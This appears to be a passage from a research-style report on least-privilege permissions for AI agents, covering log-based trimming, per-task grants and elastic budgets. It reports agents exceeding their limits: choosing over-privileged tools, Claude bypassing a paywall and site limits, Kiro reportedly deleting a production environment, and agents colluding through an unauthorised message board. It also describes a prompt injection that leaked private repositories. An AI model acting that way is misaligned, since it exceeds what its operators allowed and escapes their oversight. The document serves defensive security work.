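Suppose a customer support agent holds 40 permissions and does ten kinds of task, such as refunding an order or resetting a password. Each kind needs four permissions, and no two kinds share any. If the agent does every kind of task over 90 days, it uses all 40 permissions, so its usage ratio is 100% and its measured gap is zero, even though during each task it holds ten times as many permissions as it needs.

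The *per-task gap* is the share of an agent's permissions that it holds during a task but doesn't need for that task. The table compares it with the gap that 90 days of logs would show.

| Identity | Permissions held | Used in 90 days | Needed for one run | 90-day gap | Per-task gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbnail function with a narrow policy | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0% | 0% |
| Support agent | 40 | 40 | 4 | 0% | 90% |
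| Support agent with a broader role | 2,000 | 40 | 4 | 98% | 99.8% |

Using logs to trim permissions is clearly worthwhile for the agent with the broader role, since it removes 1,960 of them. But that agent still has 36 spare permissions in every run, and nothing in the logs justifies removing them. Those 36 may also be more dangerous than most of the 1,960, because the agent needs them for real work such as paying refunds.

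Conventional software can also have a per-task gap, as the five database functions in the PrivLess study did when they shared one policy. A developer can simply give each function its own policy, because the code determines what each one does. An agent's actions depend on the model's output at run time.

The 90-day gap also depends on how busy the agent has been. Suppose the ten kinds of task are equally common and arrive at random. After *n* runs, the chance that a given kind has not yet appeared is 0.9ⁿ. If the company trims the role then, the next task has the same chance of failing.

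| Runs in the log | Permissions used, on average | Chance that the next task fails after trimming |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 90% |
| 5 | 16 | 59% |
| 10 | 26 | 35% |
| 20 | 35 | 12% |
| 50 | 40 | 0.5% |

An agent takes about 29 runs on average to encounter all ten kinds of task. If a company trims the agent's permissions after five runs, the next task will probably fail. If it waits for 50 runs, it will find almost nothing to remove. A low usage ratio for a new agent may therefore mean only that the agent hasn't done much yet.

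Users can also ask an agent to do a new kind of task at any time, and it may be able to do it without any new code. Someone has to write code before a conventional program can do something new, which gives the company an occasion to review the program's access policy.

Parkinson and colleagues describe a similar problem with a coding assistant connected to GitHub. With a broad access token, the assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository its user can access. To summarise the open issues in one repository, it needs only two read-only tools in that repository. A token that only allowed reading that repository would be enough for this task, but the user might next ask the assistant to fix a failing build, which requires writing code.

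The unused tools matter because an agent may follow instructions contained in the text it reads. In one reported attack, a malicious instruction in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish their contents. Parkinson and colleagues note that a token limited to reading the public repository would have prevented this. Removing the permissions that logs show as unused might not have, because an agent that regularly works on private repositories uses its permission to read them.

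### Tasks with more than one minimal set of permissions

The support agent example assumes that each task needs a particular set of four permissions. In practice, an agent may be able to do the same task with different sets of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) tests how often this happens, using the permission tables that Google and Microsoft publish for their services. On Microsoft Graph, through which programs access mail, files and other Microsoft data, 29.8% to 33.3% of tasks have more than one smallest sufficient grant. The share for Google is 3.2%.

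Permissions that let an agent complete the same task always allow different operations. Suppose an agent can find the time of a meeting by reading either calendars or email. If it has always used the calendar, a log analysis would mark the email permission as unused, even though the agent might use email the next time the calendar is unavailable. Removing the email permission may still be right, but the log can't show which of the two permissions is safer.

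Ranking the grants by risk doesn't always settle the choice either. Microsoft's scale assigns the same risk level to a grant that reaches 355 endpoints (the addresses programs use to call a service) and one that reaches 11.

### Misuse without an attacker

Unused permissions are usually considered a risk because an attacker who takes over an identity could use them. A conventional program rarely uses them on its own, because no line of its code requires them. An AI agent can choose any action that its tools and permissions allow, so unused permissions can lead to harm even without an attacker.

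Experiments suggest that agents often choose more access than they need. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios, in which six agents chose an over-privileged tool more than 30% of the time although a weaker one would have been enough. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) describes a similar result from ToolPrivBench, a benchmark that may be the same test. Models often chose a more powerful tool than necessary, especially after a temporary failure. If a refused request has the same effect as a temporary failure, removing one permission could lead an agent to use a more powerful one it still holds.

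There are also cases from real use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended action by its Claude models:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- working around a restriction on data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get around limits in a tool for fetching web pages

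Kanchwala's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Paywall To Pull Georgia Vote-Count Data Without Authorisation* describes one of the cases Anthropic has found. Without human authorisation, Claude requested a token to query a dashboard of vote counts whose operator normally charges for the data. The counts were public totals, and Claude did not access or change any voter registration records. Anthropic considers the real-world impact of the cases it has found minimal.

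These cases show that an agent can go beyond its task even when no attacker is involved. They are weaker evidence about unused cloud permissions, because Claude mostly got around other people's restrictions instead of using rights its own role already held. A narrower cloud policy would not have stopped it from requesting a token on someone else's website. The link-shortening cases show that a list of permitted actions can understate what an agent can reach, since a seemingly harmless short link can lead to a page the tool was meant to block.

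Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). This works whether or not the model would have behaved well, but it rules out any evaluation that needs the live web.

### The Kiro interruption at AWS

A case at Amazon is closer to the permissions gap. In December 2025, an interruption affected AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* reports that it lasted 13 hours and notes that the Financial Times based its account on four unnamed people. According to that account, as relayed in CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, Amazon's coding agent Kiro decided to "delete and re-create the environment".

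Amazon denies that AI was the cause. It blames user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. A spokesperson told The Stack that an engineer had been using a role with broader permissions than expected. The spokesperson also said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before taking any action.

The two accounts differ on what to blame, but their descriptions of the permissions are compatible. If both are accurate, the role was too broad and the agent chose a destructive way to solve a problem. Amazon is right that an engineer could have deleted the environment with the same role. A script could have too, but only if someone had written the delete command into it. An agent can choose deletion on its own, so giving it an overly broad role is riskier than giving the same role to a script.

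The Financial Times article, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, adds that, according to employees, Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave the tools the same permissions as that person. The engineers also did not need a second person's approval, which is normally required. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. The newspaper also reported a second incident involving AI tools, but Amazon calls the claim that this incident affected AWS "entirely false".

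Neither side has said whether anyone had used the role to delete an environment in the previous 90 days. If someone had, trimming permissions based on usage logs would have left that one in place. Requiring a second person's approval could have prevented the interruption in either case.

### Agents with borrowed or shared identities

If an agent works under a person's identity, the log may not show which of them performed an action. Suppose an engineer's role holds 500 permissions. She uses 60 of them, and an agent working under the same role uses 30, including 20 that she also uses. The log shows 70 in use. Trimming the role to those 70 would remove 430 permissions without breaking any of their current work, but the agent would keep 40 that it has never used. Those 40 can't be identified from the log unless it separates the agent's requests from the engineer's.

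The Hacker News' *We Built An Agent That Broke All of Our Security Rules* (2026) describes the same problem with agents that work in a web browser. Such an agent inherits its user's privileges, which obscures the agent's identity and the scope of its task.

Sharing a role among several agents causes a similar problem. If ten agents each do one of the ten support tasks but share a role with 40 permissions, the 90-day gap is zero and the per-task gap is 90%, as with the single agent. Giving each agent its own role with four permissions reduces both gaps to zero. Parkinson and colleagues note that industry guidance recommends a dedicated identity and a specific scope for each agent, but that this is often hard to do for general-purpose agents, whose tasks vary.

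Separate identities don't fully solve the problem if agents can delegate tasks to one another. Pogorelec reports that some of the agents Arrakis examined could pass a task to another agent with separate credentials. The first agent then receives the result without holding the permissions needed to produce it. This resembles the confused deputy attack on vendor roles, but it can happen without deception.

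Suppose one agent can read customer records and another can send email outside the company. Neither can do both, but together they can send the records to anyone. If each agent uses all its permissions, neither will appear in a report on unused access. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes checking for such combinations when a company designs its agents, so that it can redesign the permissions or require approval.

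Agents may also work together in ways nobody planned. Pogorelec describes an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, into security tests at OpenAI. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board. In such a case, any single agent's permissions are a poor guide to what the group can do.

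### Agents that repeat themselves

Some agents behave much like ordinary workloads. An agent that reads incoming invoices, looks up the supplier and records the amount might use the same four permissions in nearly every run. Its logs should then predict the permissions it needs almost as well as the thumbnail function's logs predict that function's.

A company can find such agents by comparing the number of permissions used in a typical run with the total used over 90 days. If an agent uses four in a typical run and five over 90 days, removing the permissions it hasn't used in that period will bring its access close to what each task needs. If it uses four in a typical run but 40 over 90 days, the same trimming will leave most of the gap between the permissions it has and those each task uses. The comparison requires logs that show which run each request belongs to, which is another reason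 to give agents their own identities.

Removing unused permissions is arguably more valuable for the invoice agent than for a conventional program with the same role. The agent's logs are just as predictable, but it could use an unneeded permission on its own initiative or because someone hid an instruction in an invoice. The company should compare granted and used permissions again whenever it changes the model or its instructions, because the old logs record how the previous version behaved.

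This approach doesn't work for agents whose main purpose is to handle varied requests. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) observes that agents are valuable because they are flexible, and that this flexibility tempts developers to give them broad sets of tools and credentials from the start.

### Granting permissions for each task

The alternative is to give an agent permissions for one task at a time. On AWS, a separate program could assume the support agent's role in a session limited to the four permissions required for a refund, and pass only the resulting temporary token to the agent. For the next task, the agent would get a new token with a different four permissions. The program has to be outside the agent's control, because an agent that has read a malicious instruction might otherwise request all 40 permissions.

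Granting permissions per task is a form of just-in-time access, but it is narrower than granting a whole role for an hour. It can also be combined with trimming. A company can use logs to help reduce the role from 2,000 permissions to 40, and the separate program can then choose four of the 40 for each task.

Cloud permissions can enforce only part of what a task requires. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* divides least privilege for agents into five levels:

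- which tools the agent can see
- whether the current step needs the tool that the agent has chosen
- the details of the request, such as the recipient of a message or the amount of a payment
- how much data the tool returns to the model
- how much authority the agent passes on to another agent

A cloud policy might let a support agent write to the refunds table, but it usually can't limit a refund to the price of the order, so the refund tool has to enforce that limit.

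Current agent software often can't make such fine distinctions. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes privilege management in existing agents as limited. One of them, IronClaw, has only four tool permissions, covering actions such as reading workspace files. With so few permissions, a task may need most of them, and a per-task grant would then barely differ from a permanent one.

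### A test of per-task grants

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) compares permissions chosen for each task with permissions chosen for a whole department. It uses 600 written tasks at an invented company with six departments. Each task is labelled with the permissions it requires, from a set of 15 that includes reading a database and sending external email. Noyan weighted each permission from 1 to 3 according to its risk, so an agent that holds all 15 has a total of 31 points.

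Noyan trained a small language model on 500 of the tasks to predict the required permissions from a task's description, and tested it on the other 100. The model had to be more confident to grant a high-risk permission than a low-risk one.

| Permissions granted | Average number per task | Risk points removed | Tasks denied a needed permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 | 15 | 0% | 0% |
| Those of the department | 11.5 | 27.9% | 2% |
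| The model's choice, within those of the department | 2.4 | 84.4% | 23% |

The fairest measure of the benefit compares the second and third rows, because few companies would give every agent every permission. The model removed 78% of the risk points that remained after each department's limits were applied. The improvement came almost entirely from looking at individual tasks.

Noyan did not test trimming from logs, but the limits for each department give a rough idea of how it would perform. If an agent did all of a department's tasks for long enough, its logs would contain every permission those tasks needed. Trimming would remove the department's permissions that no task used and keep the rest for every task. It would therefore remove at least about as many risk points as the department limits did, but probably far fewer than choosing permissions for each task.

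The 84.4% also includes permissions that the model should have granted, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. In Noyan's data, the permissions that the model correctly granted averaged about 4.3 of the 31 points, so a perfect system could have removed at most about 86%. The model had little excess left to remove, and its main weakness was refusing permissions that tasks needed.

Before the experiments, Noyan set two conditions for realistic use. Fewer than 10% of tasks could lack a needed permission, and the model's precision, the share of its grants that were correct, had to be at least 0.90. No version of the model met both. In the main comparison, Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger general-purpose model, denied a needed permission to only 11% of tasks but gave 42% at least one permission they didn't need.

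The results may not carry over to a real company. The tasks are short descriptions written for an invented policy, and 15 broad permissions are far easier to predict than the thousands of actions in a cloud. An attacker who can change the task description could also trick the model into granting too much. Trimming permissions based on logs avoids this problem because the limits don't depend on the task description.

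### Blocking dangerous combinations

Noyan tested fixed rules that bar agents from holding certain permissions together. Under one rule, an agent that can read a database loses the right to send web requests, because with both it could send data to outsiders. Departments whose work requires both are exempt.

When the model was working, these rules changed nothing. When Noyan switched it off, so that each agent held all its department's permissions, the rules removed 11.5% to 13.6% of the risk points in three departments. They also blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks.

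Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 didn't need both of the permissions that triggered a rule. The agent held both only because its department did. Noyan suggests blocking one permission only after the agent has used the other, but did not test this. The result also supports per-task grants, because a rule against a combination blocks far fewer tasks unnecessarily when an agent holds only what its current task needs.

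### The cost of refusals

Tight grants make agents less useful, and the cost grows with the number of tasks. If 23% of tasks lack a permission and an agent does five in a row, the chance that it finishes all five without interruption is:

0.77⁵ = 27%

An agent that does 100 tasks a day would be interrupted about 2,070 times in 90 days. Sonrai's customers made an average of six access requests in the same period. The settings are very different, but the figures show why a company might accept some unused permissions to reduce interruptions.

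People may also stop reading permission prompts. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor's finding that users of its coding agent approved 93% of them. Those users weren't necessarily careless, since most of the requests may have been reasonable. But if people approve nearly everything by habit, the prompts take time and provide little protection. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* therefore recommends judging authorization systems by wrongful refusals, delays and the burden on users, as well as by the attacks they prevent.

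A company can reduce interruptions by limiting only the riskier permissions to the tasks that need them. The support agent could keep permanent access to delivery dates and product descriptions, but receive the right to pay a refund only for a refund task. The agent could then be wrongly refused only the few permissions that could do serious harm.

Developers can also try to make agents choose less powerful tools. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) proposes training that defines the permissions sufficient for each task and penalises the model only for exceeding them. Developers could also show agents how powerful each tool is. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, already lets developers attach hints about a tool's effects, but *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool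 Selection?* found no earlier evaluation of whether agents use them. Neither approach can replace enforced limits, because a malicious instruction might still cause a well-trained agent to use any permission it holds.

### Permissions that expand and contract

Parkinson and colleagues propose a compromise between permanent grants and approval for every task, which they call *elastic least privilege*. It works as follows:

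1. The agent's owner sets a small baseline of permissions that the agent always holds, and an outer limit on what it can request.
2. When a task needs more than the baseline, the agent asks a separate program, which grants the permission for a limited time.
3. Each extra permission uses up part of a budget that refills over time. More powerful permissions cost more, for example 1 point for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration.
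4. The agent can see these costs and can give a permission back early.
5. If the agent keeps needing the same permission for legitimate work, the owner can add it to the baseline.

The last step uses logs much as trimming does, but to decide which permissions an agent should hold permanently, rather than every permission it may ever use. The GitHub assistant could permanently hold read permission for one repository and receive write permission for it while it fixes the build.

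The cost also rises as an agent approaches a forbidden combination. The example in the proposal forbids an agent to have all three of untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send information out or change something. If *φ* is the share of these three properties that the agent has, the cost is multiplied by:

1 / (1 − *φ*)

The cost is 1.5 times normal for an agent with one of the three and 3 times normal for an agent with two. The program refuses any request that would give an agent all three.

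These properties stay with the agent for the rest of the session, even after the permission that introduced them expires. If the agent has read a customer's records, revoking its database access doesn't remove the records from the text the model is working with. An agent that does a database task and then a web task in the same session could therefore leak data even if it never held both permissions at once. Giving the support agent four permissions at a time protects against this only if the agent also starts each task without the data from the last one.

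The proposal is still untested. Parkinson and colleagues say it is an open question how well it would work in practice, including whether agents would reliably take the costs into account. The separate program enforces the budget even if they don't, but an agent that ignores the costs could use up its budget on unnecessary permissions and have none left for the permissions a later task needs.
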